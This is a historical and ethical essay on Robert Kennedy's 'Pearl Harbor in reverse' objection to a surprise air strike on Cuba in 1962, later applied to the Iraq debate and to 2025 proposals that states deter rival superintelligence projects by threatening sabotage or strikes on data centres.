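# Robert Kennedy's "Pearl Harbor in Reverse" Objection and Preventive Strikes on AI Projects

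## October 1962: the argument against an unannounced air strike on Cuba

In October 1962, some of President John F. Kennedy's advisers argued that an American attack on Cuba without warning would be "Pearl Harbor in reverse," repeating the wrong that Japan had done to the United States in 1941. Later writers associated the argument with the President's brother Robert Kennedy, then attorney general. It bears on AI policy because, since 2025, some strategists have proposed that states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects and, if sabotage fails, to bomb them. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

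### The missiles and the options

American intelligence discovered Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 15 October 1962. President Kennedy learned of them the next morning and called together a group of senior officials, the Executive Committee or ExComm, which met in secret over the following week. He taped many of the meetings. On 22 October he told the country about the missiles and announced a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine", to stop offensive weapons from reaching the island. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, the United States pledged not to invade Cuba and privately promised to remove its missiles from Turkey. Bernstein (2012), in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, estimates that the United States had about 27,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 3,000.

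ExComm weighed four main courses: an air strike without warning, an air strike after a warning to Khrushchev, an invasion, and a blockade. It considered air strikes of several sizes, and *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) gives the figures the advisers had on 18 October. A strike on the missile and nuclear storage sites alone would take 52 sorties (single flights by single aircraft). Adding Soviet-built bombers and modern fighters to the targets would double that to 104, and adding other aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles would bring it to 194. Attacking every military target to prepare for an invasion would take 2,002.

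Men of that generation needed no explanation of the comparison with 1941. On the morning of 7 December, 353 Japanese aircraft attacked the American naval base at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii, damaged or destroyed 21 ships and nearly 350 aircraft, and killed more than 2,400 Americans. The attack was less clear-cut than people remember, as the political scientist Tierney (2007) points out in *Pearl Harbor in Reverse*. The Japanese did not aim at civilians, and Tokyo had meant to break off relations half an hour beforehand, but its message arrived hours late. ExComm did not discuss these details, and its members treated the attack as the standard example of wrongful conduct.

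Pearl Harbor was a surprise attack, meaning one made without warning, whatever its motive. It was also preventive, because Japan wanted to stop a danger that it expected later but that was not yet imminent. A state attacks preemptively when it believes that the other side is about to strike. The air strike on Cuba would have been both a surprise and preventive. Its supporters worried about what the missiles would let Khrushchev do in Berlin and Latin America in the months ahead, and did not claim that he was about to fire them. The President did once speak of "the preemptive action that we took in Cuba" (in Naftali and Zelikow's transcription) when he imagined how Europeans would complain about a strike, but he was using the word loosely.

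### 16 to 18 October: from a surprise strike to a warning

On the morning of Tuesday 16 October, ExComm hardly discussed morality. Most of those present wanted to bomb the missile sites without warning, before crews could make the missiles ready. The President thought that warning the allies meant warning everybody, and that the Soviets might respond by announcing that the missiles would soon carry nuclear warheads. Robert Kennedy wanted to go further and invade. That evening he wondered aloud about a pretext, perhaps an incident at the American base at Guantánamo Bay, or a ship: "sink the Maine again or something". (The Maine was the American battleship whose loss in Havana harbour in 1898 helped to bring on war with Spain.) In *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy (1969) says he wrote the President a note saying he now knew how Tojo, Japan's wartime prime minister, felt, but this fits badly with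 what he said on the tapes that day.

General Marshall Carter, deputy director of the CIA, was the first to mention Pearl Harbor as a reason for caution, after the President had left the evening meeting. Carter was worried about escalation. He said that what might follow such a strike "just frightens the hell out of me". When McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, asked what he meant, Carter explained that destroying the missiles would be a beginning and not an end. Japan's successful attack in 1941 had likewise led to almost four years of war.

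Carter's superior, John McCone, turned the comparison into a moral one the next morning. In a memorandum he took to his meeting with the President, quoted by Tierney, he wrote that the missiles had to go, but that if the United States acted without warning it would have to live with a "Pearl Harbor indictment". He proposed an ultimatum, with air strikes after 24 hours if the Soviets did not dismantle the missiles. The moral argument therefore entered the debate in support of a strike with warning, and McCone did not hold to it for long. Naftali and Zelikow report that he supported Secretary of State Dean Rusk's case that same night for hitting the missile sites with no prior negotiation.

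George Ball, Rusk's deputy, pressed the point harder. In a memorandum he wrote on Wednesday night, he recalled that the United States had tried Japanese as war criminals over the "sneak attack". He argued that a surprise strike on Cuba would go against the country's traditions and "condemn us as hypocrites in the opinion of the world". Ball also thought the missiles made little strategic difference, which made it easier for him to recommend a blockade.

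By Thursday 18 October, analysts had found sites for a second type of missile with twice the range of the first, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, now unanimously wanted an invasion. Much of that day's meeting was about whether to warn Khrushchev before a strike. The President had raised one difficulty after another with warning him when Ball said, "A course of action where we strike without warning is like Pearl Harbor." He said one might expect such conduct from the Soviet Union, but not from the United States.

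Tierney treats this as the turning point, and a good deal in the transcript supports him. The President had feared that a warning would provoke Khrushchev to seize West Berlin, but he now said that Khrushchev would take Berlin anyway. A little later he sketched a plan to reveal the missiles on Friday and bomb them on Saturday, saying, "It isn't Pearl Harbor in that sense. We've told everybody." When General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, offered Sunday instead, the President remarked that Sunday had "historic disadvantages". Robert Kennedy said that Ball had "a hell of a good point", which came down to "what kind of a country we are". He added the disparity in strength to Ball's complaint about surprise. For fifteen years, he said, Americans had talked about a Soviet first strike and said that they would never do such a thing, and now they were proposing to do it "to a small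 country".

The President had only partly changed his mind. Just before he sketched his plan, he was still drawn to the idea that Khrushchev might accept a quick strike once it was done, as the West had accepted the Soviet suppression of Hungary in 1956. The warning he had in mind would announce that the missiles existed, but not that he was about to bomb them. Later in the meeting he considered giving Khrushchev twelve hours to get his people out, and by the end he seems to have settled on some form of notice. The published transcript has him saying "We have to decide in advance we'd do it", which leaves open whether he would give notice. Tierney, who listened to the tape, hears "how much time in advance", which implies that only the timing remained to be decided.

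Robert Kennedy wavered too. During the meeting he called a blockade "a very slow death". After the President left, he said he supported one, and then pressed Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, on whether that meant letting the Soviets build as many missiles as they liked.

### 19 October: Robert Kennedy's speech

The President met the Joint Chiefs on Friday morning, and they recommended a massive strike without warning. General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force called a blockade "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich", the 1938 agreement that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia. But Taylor conceded that they could never be sure of destroying all the missiles, and that the attack would do great damage to America's alliances.

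The President then left on a campaign trip, and his advisers continued the argument at the State Department. Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962) reproduces the official minutes. Bundy now wanted an air strike, which he thought would remove the bases in a "clean surgical operation". Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, agreed with him, as did Taylor, McCone and Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary. Robert Kennedy replied that a strike would be very difficult for the President "with all the memory of Pearl Harbor". He said that for 175 years the United States had not been that kind of country, and that "a sneak attack was not in our traditions". Thousands of Cubans would die without warning, he said, and many Russians with them. He wanted action that was firm enough to show that the missiles must go but left the Soviets room to pull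 back.

Tierney calls the note-taker Ralph Meeker, but the official list of participants has Leonard C. Meeker, a State Department lawyer. The first-person remarks in the minutes, which set out the legal case for a quarantine, are plainly his.

Dillon said years afterwards that the speech had converted him and nearly everyone else. Robert Kennedy gave it partly because the President, who was away, had asked him to build a consensus for the blockade. But that afternoon Robert Kennedy also told the group that it would be better for their children and grandchildren if the United States faced the Soviet threat and eliminated it now, since the risks would be greater later and the chances of success worse. That is the standard argument for preventive action. He objected to surprise, and to a large country's use of it against a small one, but not to acting early.

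### How giving up surprise led to a blockade

On its face, the objection did not rule out a strike after warning, the option both McCone and the President had started with. ExComm turned to a blockade because a strike with warning looked much worse than one without.

The planned strike was growing for reasons unrelated to giving notice. By Thursday the planners had added at least three targets to the sixteen on their list, and Taylor said that they would have to hit the anti-aircraft sites as well. By Sunday 21 October the plan had reached 500 sorties, according to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Naftali and Zelikow attribute the growth first to newly found targets and then to added escorts, attacks on air defences and reconnaissance. "You are defeating yourselves with your own cleverness, gentlemen," Taylor told the other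 chiefs when he saw one revision.

A warning would have made this large operation less certain to succeed. Taylor expected the defenders to move their aircraft as soon as they heard. The President asked whether they would also move the mobile missiles into the woods. McNamara thought reconnaissance could keep track of the missiles for 24 hours, but he would not rule out that crews could make them ready to fire in that time. LeMay was certain that they would disappear. This part of the military case against a warning was mistaken. Naftali and Zelikow note that the missiles were far too large to hide in dense woods, though American officials took several more days to realise it.

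A warning would also give Khrushchev time to act. He might threaten Berlin, or the American missiles in Turkey and Italy. McCone pointed out that he might declare the Cuban sites to be Soviet bases, so that an attack on them became an attack on the Soviet Union. Or he might propose a summit, and the United States could not easily leave the talks to start bombing. McNamara saw this as the great drawback of warning him: "once you start down that course he outmaneuvers you."

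A blockade also gave warning, but it did not depend on surprise, and it killed nobody at the outset. On Friday afternoon McNamara and other defence officials came to think they could still bomb the missiles later if the blockade failed. Robert Kennedy took particular note of this, and by evening he firmly supported the blockade as a first step. Taylor had argued that morning that there would be no later chance, because the missiles would be operational within days. Bundy objected that a blockade would not remove the missiles already in Cuba. Neither man got a full answer. The President decided in favour of the blockade at a meeting on Saturday afternoon (National Security Council, 1962), but the next day he still ordered the Air Force to be ready to strike from Monday morning.

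### The practical reasons

ExComm had strong reasons against the strike that had nothing to do with Pearl Harbor. McNamara estimated on Thursday that it would kill at least several hundred Soviet citizens, and that Khrushchev would have to respond strongly. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, called this "by far the strongest argument" against it. The President repeatedly raised the danger to Berlin. He told the Joint Chiefs that if the Soviets took the city by force in reprisal, his only choice left would be to fire nuclear weapons, and the allies, who already thought America "slightly demented" about Cuba, would blame him for the loss. The most important reason was that the bombers might miss some of their targets. In Naftali and Zelikow's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, Taylor says on the first evening, "We'll never get it all, Mr. President."

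By the end of the week, the moral and practical arguments against a strike were no longer separate. On Sunday, Robert Kennedy gave two reasons for opposing one: it would be "a Pearl Harbor type of attack", and it might lead to general nuclear war. On Monday, the President said he had dropped the idea because a strike would have brought "all the difficulties of Pearl Harbor and not have finished the job". Those difficulties included a nearly fatal shock to the Western alliance, so his Pearl Harbor comparison was also partly about consequences. His remark doesn't show what he would have done if the Air Force had been able to guarantee that it would destroy every missile.

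Tierney argues that the comparison was enough to make the President reject a strike without warning. That is probably too strong. When the President dictated a private summary of the debate near midnight on 18 October, only hours after Ball's speech, he spoke of Berlin, the allies and Soviet reprisals but did not mention Pearl Harbor. The comparison was also useful as a public explanation. On 22 October Robert Kennedy suggested telling people that the government had not considered air strikes because it could not carry out an operation like Pearl Harbor, which would avoid having to discuss the practical difficulties. Rusk proposed replacing "not considered" with "not done", because they had considered little else for days. Still, the argument shifted the private discussion taped on Thursday, and Robert Kennedy's private notes put Pearl Harbor first among the reasons for the decision. The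 safest reading is that the comparison made a strike without notice very hard to defend inside the room, and that the military and diplomatic drawbacks of giving notice ruled out a strike with warning.

### Covert sabotage

During this debate, the Kennedy administration was also attacking Cuba in secret through Operation Mongoose, a CIA campaign of raids and subversion against Fidel Castro's government that had begun about a year earlier. On the afternoon of 16 October, between the first two ExComm meetings, Robert Kennedy met the officials who ran it, told them the President was dissatisfied with their progress, and went over a new, more active sabotage programme with them. They discussed sending Cuban exiles to attack the missile sites but seem to have agreed that this was not feasible. The next day, according to Tierney, the President approved a set of operations that included a grenade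 attack on the Chinese embassy in Havana.

The exiles' sabotage raids were also unannounced attacks by a large country on a small one, yet nobody in ExComm compared them to Pearl Harbor. Tierney's explanation is that a moral analogy depends on resemblance, and a raid by exiles did not look like December 1941 the way bombers arriving without warning did. Secrecy probably helped too, because much of the case against the air strike concerned how it would look to allies and to history, and a government can deny a raid. But Bernstein argues that the Soviets and Cubans could have mistaken new sabotage raids that week for the start of an American attack and retaliated directly against the United States, a possibility the Kennedys had apparently not noticed.

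## 1965 to today: the memoir, the critics and the Iraq debate

### How the argument became Robert Kennedy's

Within six weeks of the crisis, the Saturday Evening Post credited the argument to Robert Kennedy. Its article *In Time of Crisis* (Alsop and Bartlett, 1962) called him "the leading dove" and reported that he had argued passionately that an air strike would be "a Pearl Harbor in reverse". The article left George Ball, who had pressed the comparison before him, off its list of doves and placed McCone, who had raised it first as a moral point, among the hawks. Charles Bartlett was a friend of both Kennedy brothers, and White (2007), in *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, describes how Robert Kennedy used him during the crisis to carry a message to a Soviet intelligence officer.

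Theodore Sorensen, the President's speechwriter, made the story famous with a scene in his 1965 book *Kennedy*. In Tierney's summary of it, Robert Kennedy handed Sorensen a note on Wednesday 17 October, while Acheson was urging an attack. The note read, "I now know how Tojo felt when he was planning Pearl Harbor." Robert Kennedy then told Acheson that the President was not going to be "the Tojo of the 60s". Elie Abel's *The Missile Crisis* repeated the anecdote a year later.

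Robert Kennedy's account, *Thirteen Days*, came out after his assassination in June 1968. McCall's magazine paid $1,000,000 for the 21,000-word manuscript and ran it in its November issue, according to Time's *Bobby's View*. A note printed with the newspaper serial states that Kennedy dictated it in 1967 from diaries and memory, and that Sorensen made small corrections. The historian Sheldon Stern, in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, thinks Kennedy originally meant it to appear during the President's 1964 re-election campaign. Kenneth O'Donnell, a White House aide who read a version about six months after the President's death, is supposed to have said, "I thought your brother was president during the missile crisis." Kennedy replied, "He's not running, and I am." He ran for the Senate that year.

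In the memoir, Robert Kennedy grants that the military case for a strike may have been valid, but he objects that Acheson and the others were still advocating "a surprise attack by a very large nation against a very small one". He writes that the United States could not do that and keep its moral position at home and around the world. He adds that the group spent more time on this moral question in the first five days than on any other single matter. He says it considered giving notice by a letter to Khrushchev 24 hours ahead, a letter to Castro, or leaflets listing the targets, but dropped all these ideas "for military or other reasons".

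### What the tapes do to this account

Stern was the historian at the Kennedy Library and the first person outside ExComm to hear the tapes. He had assumed that *Thirteen Days* was broadly accurate, but came to regard its version of the meetings as largely fictional. In *Robert Caro and the Mythical Cuban Missile Crisis*, he calls the claim about the moral question "absolutely false" and says that morality was not one of the dominant themes. Tierney counts about a dozen mentions of Pearl Harbor over a week of meetings. The tapes don't cover the sessions at the State Department, where Robert Kennedy made his speech of 19 October, but the written minutes do little to support the memoir. In the memoir, Kennedy answers Acheson with a plea for the blockade early in the week. According to White, McCone's minutes of 17 October attribute that reply to Llewellyn Thompson.

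The evidence for the Tojo note is weaker. Nobody has found the note, and the two men who described it disagree about when Robert Kennedy wrote it and for whom. Sorensen says he received it on the Wednesday, while in the memoir Robert Kennedy passes it to the President on the Tuesday. The exchange with Acheson is also missing from the official record of the meeting. Because Robert Kennedy was calling for an invasion at the time, Tierney concludes that he changed his mind later and that Sorensen embellished the story. White accepts the note but thinks Robert Kennedy meant it literally, that he was planning an attack and now knew how that felt. Either way, the note is poor evidence that he objected on the first day to a surprise attack.

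Stern's correction sometimes goes too far. The historian Matthew Hayes argued in 2019 that Robert Kennedy pressed for every alternative and helped to persuade the others of the blockade's merits. In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis and the Trollope Ploy Myth*, Stern replies that Robert Kennedy accepted the blockade only after the President had announced it. The minutes of 19 October contradict this, and so does Dillon's recollection that Robert Kennedy's speech changed his mind. Stern is more convincing when he calls the Pearl Harbor argument the one significant occasion on which Robert Kennedy backed away from force. Robert Kennedy did not invent the argument or apply it consistently, but he made it at a meeting where it mattered.

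### The argument in steps

Robert Kennedy meant to add to *Thirteen Days* a discussion of the ethical question of what gives any government the right to bring its people, and perhaps everyone, under the threat of nuclear destruction. He died without writing it, so in the memoir he asserts a principle but hardly defends it. The following reconstruction draws on the memoir, his speech of 19 October and Ball's memorandum.

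1. Japan did wrong when it attacked Pearl Harbor, and Americans have condemned it ever since.
2. The attack was wrong because Japan made it without warning.
3. An unannounced air strike on Cuba would also be an attack without warning.
4. It would be worse in one respect, because a very large country would be attacking a very small one and killing thousands of people who had no chance to get away.
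5. A country that does what it has condemned in others loses its moral standing, and no military advantage is worth that loss.
6. Therefore the United States must not bomb Cuba without warning.

Most of the later disagreement is about the second step. Pearl Harbor was a surprise attack, but it was also unprovoked and preventive, and it opened a war of conquest. Anyone who thinks one of these other features made it wrong will draw a different lesson.

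The fifth step has a different weakness. It conflates the principle that some acts are beneath a country, whatever the military gain, with the prediction that allies will be appalled, a reaction that a large enough gain might outweigh. Tierney finds that both conscience and world opinion influenced ExComm, but finds little sign that anyone feared the American public would object to a surprise strike. Members worried instead that voters would find a blockade too weak. The 1962 record therefore offers little support for the memoir's phrase about America's moral position "at home."

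The conclusion also requires very little. On 25 October, with the blockade in place, Robert Kennedy suggested that bombing a missile base might be better than a clash at sea. As White quotes him, the United States would tell the Soviets "to get out of that vicinity in 10 minutes" and then bomb the base. That warning would hardly have given Khrushchev time to back down.

### Acheson's reply

Acheson had rejected the comparison from the start. *Kennedy was out of his depth* (The Press, 1971) reported an interview with Life magazine in which he recalled telling the President that it was "a silly way to analyse a problem". He answered it most fully in Esquire in February 1969, a few months after the memoir appeared. In a passage that Tierney quotes, he wrote that Japan had attacked a fleet thousands of miles from its shores without provocation or warning, whereas the Soviet Union had put weapons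 capable of "lethal injury" ninety miles from the American coast while denying it. The Soviet Union had done so some 140 years after the Monroe Doctrine, the 1823 declaration that the United States would treat new European interference in the Americas as a threat to itself. Acheson asked how much more warning the United States had to give.

The Soviets did deceive the United States. Ambassador Dobrynin had assured Robert Kennedy in September that there would be no such missiles, and Foreign Minister Gromyko told the President much the same on 18 October. The Kennedys themselves compared this to 1941, and Bartlett carried the message that the President was angry and was reminded of Japan's deceit before Pearl Harbor. So the United States had a grievance in 1962 that Japan had lacked in 1941. But a grievance bears on whether a country may use force at all, and Robert Kennedy objected to using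 it without notice. Most of the people he expected the bombs to kill were Cubans, who had taken no part in the deception.

Acheson (1964) said in *Dean G. Acheson Oral History Interview* that short-range missiles ninety miles away were a surer threat than long-range ones about 5,000 miles away. He added that the United States might never be able to deal with the nearby missiles if it waited until they were "pointing at our hearts and ready to shoot". Robert Kennedy accepted this argument for acting early, but it justifies surprise only if a warning would have allowed time for the missiles to become ready, which McNamara would not rule out.

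In the same interview, Acheson said the missile sites were not near centres of population, so a strike on them would kill mostly Russians. He thought bombing the airfields near Havana would be stupid, because Cuban casualties there would be terrible. His small strike would have avoided much of the complaint about a large country killing the people of a small one. But by the end of the week, the planners were offering the President a much larger strike.

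Acheson's strongest objection to the analogy is that the Soviets had been warned. President Kennedy had stated publicly on 4 September that the gravest issues would arise if they put offensive missiles in Cuba, and Robert Kennedy says in the memoir that he and his deputy drafted the statement. But this was a general threat, not notice of an attack. Notice could have let people leave the missile sites and given the Soviet government, which had just been caught in a lie, a chance to retreat. Acheson's standard would also excuse too much. American planners in 1941 thought that a war with Japan might well begin with a surprise attack, because Japan had opened its war with Russia that way in 1904, yet Americans did not think this made Pearl Harbor any better. Acheson shows that the Soviets had provoked the United States and that it had threatened to respond, but not that it could kill people without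 notice and avoid the charge it had made against Japan.

### Tierney: an effective argument and a poor comparison

Tierney thinks the Pearl Harbor analogy was sufficient to rule out a surprise strike, but he does not claim that it was necessary. The wish to let Soviet personnel leave the target area might have been enough on its own.

Tierney calls the moral likeness "superficial at most". Japan struck to win an empire in East Asia. The United States would have been removing weapons that another power had brought in by deceit, and could have defended a limited strike as proportionate. He also doubts that there was a settled rule against surprise attacks. States largely stopped declaring war after the Second World War, and few people outside Russia had protested when Japan attacked it without warning in 1904. Castro and Khrushchev already thought an American attack quite likely. Tierney argues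 that ExComm linked the two cases mostly because they looked alike, since both involved aircraft coming in from the sea.

His remarks about motive do not fully answer the objection. Robert Kennedy could have agreed that the American cause was better than Japan's and still held that a country may not do certain things even in a good cause. Tierney's doubt about the rule is more serious. If surprise is an ordinary part of war, the comparison with Pearl Harbor gets its force from other memories of Japan, such as the brutality of the war that followed.

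Why did it persuade anyone, then? Tierney lists five conditions that affect how well a moral analogy works:

- The moral rule behind it is clear. A rule against chemical weapons works better than one against bombing civilians.
- The two cases resemble each other.
- The country is not in a crisis that touches its core interests.
- The past event is vivid, and people see it in black and white.
- The past act was wrong, since it is easier to agree on what to avoid than on what to copy.

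The first three worked against the argument in 1962, because the rule was vague, the analogy was shallow and the stakes were extremely high. Tierney thinks it succeeded because Pearl Harbor was so vivid to the men in the room. The President had fought in the Pacific, and Robert Kennedy was sixteen at the time of the attack. This explains why the argument persuaded them, but it isn't evidence that they were right.

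### 2002 and 2003: from surprise to prevention

Four decades later, both sides in the debate over invading Iraq invoked Pearl Harbor. On the evening of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush wrote in his diary that "the Pearl Harbor of the 21st century" had taken place that day. His administration drew the lesson that the United States should strike at threats before they arrived. Opponents of the war compared the United States to Japan. In October 2002 Senator Edward Kennedy recalled his brother Robert's use of the analogy and said that earlier generations had rejected preventive war as immoral and impractical. Arthur Schlesinger, a former adviser to President Kennedy, told Newsweek in March 2003 that Japan had justified Pearl Harbor by the same doctrine of preventive war that Bush was following, and that an attack on Iraq would be "Pearl Harbor in reverse".

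Critics of the invasion of Iraq used the same phrase to make a different charge. They could not call the invasion a surprise, because the administration had spent months announcing it. They argued that Pearl Harbor was wrong because Japan attacked to stop a danger that had not yet come, rather than because it gave no warning. Robert Kennedy had not made that argument, and had himself favoured acting early. Schlesinger's 1978 biography helped make this easy to forget by describing Robert Kennedy as "a dove from the start".

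The new version of the objection had little effect, and Tierney offers three explanations. Pearl Harbor meant less to officials born after 1941. A land invasion that followed months of public argument looked nothing like the Japanese attack. And people remember Pearl Harbor as infamous because it was a sneak attack. Tierney suggests that Japan's preventive motive would not have made the attack as notorious if Japan had issued a clear warning or declared war first. It probably also mattered that the war's supporters had their own, more recent Pearl Harbor analogy in the attacks of 2001.

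Even so, the critics' version is not the weaker argument. A government that sends a letter the day before it attacks can escape the charge of surprise but not the charge of prevention, because a warning does not make a distant danger imminent.

### The law, and the Chinese bomb

International law is closer to Schlesinger's version than to Robert Kennedy's. The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids states to use force against each other, except with the Security Council's authority or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers think self-defence also covers preemption, which means striking first when an attack is about to happen. They usually cite the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, who wrote after British forces destroyed the steamer Caroline in 1837 that the need must be "instant, overwhelming" and leave no time for deliberation. Few accept a right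 to attack preventively, against a threat that is further off. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from later building a nuclear bomb, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

Governments that strike early therefore tend to avoid the word "preventive". In its 2002 security strategy, the Bush administration wrote of acting "pre-emptively", and after bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence. Whether a government gives warning matters much less in law. A 1907 Hague Convention does require states to give explicit warning before they open hostilities, but a warning cannot make an unlawful attack lawful. A strike on Cuba would have been hard to justify legally with or without a warning.

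The same American officials soon faced another chance to strike first. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. In April 1964 Robert Johnson, of the State Department's policy planning staff, completed a study of direct action against the Chinese facilities. He concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify great political damage or military risks, and that the United States could not be sure it had found every important site. On 15 September Bundy recorded that President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers opposed "unprovoked unilateral" military action at that time. China tested its first bomb a month later.

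The word "unprovoked" recalls the argument of 1962, but the study's case rested mainly on drawbacks, risks and the limits of American intelligence. The officials did not rule out preventive action. They were ready to discuss joint action with the Soviet Union, and they expected to look closely at bombing the nuclear sites if the United States was already fighting China for some other reason.

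## 2025: the objection applied to threats against rival AI projects

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that great powers keep each other's most ambitious AI projects under a standing threat of sabotage, whereas the officials who studied an attack on China's nuclear sites in 1964 were considering a single operation. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They are concerned with superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

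They argue that a state trying to build superintelligence alone would threaten other states whether or not it kept control of the result. Losing control would endanger everyone, including its allies. If it kept control, it might soon invent weapons that no rival could match, and perhaps defences good enough to make rivals' nuclear weapons useless. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja say that an American promise of peaceful use would not reassure Russia.

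A worried rival could climb an escalation ladder, a set of hostile steps ranked from mildest to most severe. Hendrycks and colleagues describe five:

1. Espionage, to find out what the project is doing.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly damage the work.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply.
4. Kinetic attacks, meaning attacks with physical weapons, on the data centres.
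5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Since a state could easily misjudge a rival, Hendrycks and Khoja add measures to keep the arrangement stable. Governments would tell one another which projects they would sabotage and how far they would go, so that nobody mistook an attack on a data centre for the start of a general war. They would also build large data centres far from cities and open them to AI-assisted inspection. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out all the research needed to build their successors.

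The blogger thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, separates two claims in the proposal. The first is that a rough form of MAIM already exists, because states would attack a rival AI project anyway, and the second is that governments would be wise to adopt a more careful form deliberately. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, restates the argument as a forecast that countries will use force, which is closer to the first claim. Robert Kennedy's objection doesn't count against a forecast, because it applies to a government that makes the threat its policy.

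### Who has made the comparison

Explicit comparisons with Pearl Harbor appear to be rare. The clearest is an online forum comment about something more extreme than MAIM. Another participant had suggested that the United States might be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of tasks, and use it to disarm China by destroying its advanced chips. The commenter replied that no major power would accept such a humiliation, and asked readers to imagine China doing it to the United States. The commenter thought Pearl Harbor would hardly begin to describe the American reaction.

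This argument is about consequences, so it is closer to General Carter's worry about escalation in 1962 than to Robert Kennedy's claim about national character.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) comes close to making the comparison. He likens the present rivalry to the lead-up to the Cuban Missile Crisis and warns of a "Taiwan Semiconductor Crisis". He thinks China is vulnerable to preemptive American action, and that American leaders show much less self-restraint than Harry Truman's administration did when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He also thinks China may act first, by taking control of the sea around Taiwan and of TSMC, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips.

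Ferguson does not mention Pearl Harbor, but his scenario resembles Japan's decision in 1941 more than the proposed air strike on Cuba did. Japan was the weaker power, American embargoes had cut it off from oil, and it expected its position to get worse. Ferguson's China lacks advanced chips, partly because of American export controls, and runs more risk the longer it waits. But the move he describes might be collecting customs duties on Taiwanese imports, which would not resemble the attack on Pearl Harbor.

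The most public argument about actually striking data centres began in August 2026. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, recommends that American officials use a scenario exercise to rehearse when and how they would step in to prevent a Chinese AGI. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes's view that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". According to the French site Developpez.com in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, Stokes also discusses bombing but calls it the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

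The arms analyst William Hartung said it would be extremely reckless to attack Chinese data centres because of how China might or might not use them in future. The Chinese-language site 华侨网 relayed his remark from the South China Morning Post in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026). Like the Iraq war's critics in 2003, Hartung objected to preventive attack, but the article does not mention Pearl Harbor.

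### The objection, rung by rung

Nobody seems to have applied Robert Kennedy's argument to each rung of the MAIM ladder. It has no force against the lowest rung, espionage, because governments spy on one another all the time. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI.

Covert sabotage is fully a surprise attack, because the attacker gives no notice and may never admit responsibility. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on the victim's knowing who did it. Publishing a threshold doesn't change this, since the victim still learns of an attack only from the damage, if at all. In practice, the comparison to Pearl Harbor would probably trouble few officials, because a failed training run looks nothing like a burning fleet. Operation Mongoose likewise troubled nobody in ExComm.

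A better reason to judge covert sabotage less harshly is that sabotaging a computing project need not kill anyone, whereas Robert Kennedy complained that thousands of people would die without a chance to get away. Sabotage still involves deceit, and the victim may still mistake a small secret attack for the beginning of a large one, a danger Bernstein saw in the raids on Cuba.

On the next two rungs, where the attacks are open, declaring a threshold does much more to answer the objection that the attack comes as a surprise. A government that knows what will provoke an attack can avoid provoking it. But a threshold is a general threat, like President Kennedy's public statement of 4 September 1962, which Acheson considered warning enough. People working the night shift at a data centre still wouldn't know when to leave. To satisfy Robert Kennedy, the attacker would also have to give notice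 of the attack itself.

Hendrycks and Khoja weaken this answer by defending vagueness. They argue that ambiguous thresholds can deter. They also argue that if all other communication fails, a rival will learn from early escalations that it has crossed a line, but a rival that learns this by being attacked has not been warned.

Placing data centres far from cities answers a different part of the objection by reducing the number of bystanders a strike would kill, much as Acheson thought a small strike on remote missile sites would spare most Cubans. It would not protect the people working inside the data centres.

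Public threats and secret attacks are both open to the charge of prevention. The abstract of *Superintelligence Strategy* uses the phrase "preventive sabotage". Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja preferred the word "preemption" and argued that states would see a rival with sole access to superintelligence as an "imminent threat". Yet MAIM is supposed to stop the project before anyone has superintelligence. In answer to the worry that recursion would move too fast for any response, they say that most projections put recursion months to years away from producing superintelligence. That would leave time to act, but it makes the danger hard to describe as imminent.

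A possible reply is that the last chance to act matters more than the date of the harm. Acheson said something similar about missiles that might soon be ready to fire. If a state can stop a project only during the months before it succeeds, waiting until the danger is imminent means waiting too long. This is a serious argument, but it depends on knowing which months those are. Robert Kennedy, who favoured acting early, might have accepted it. Critics of the Iraq war rejected much the same argument in 2002.

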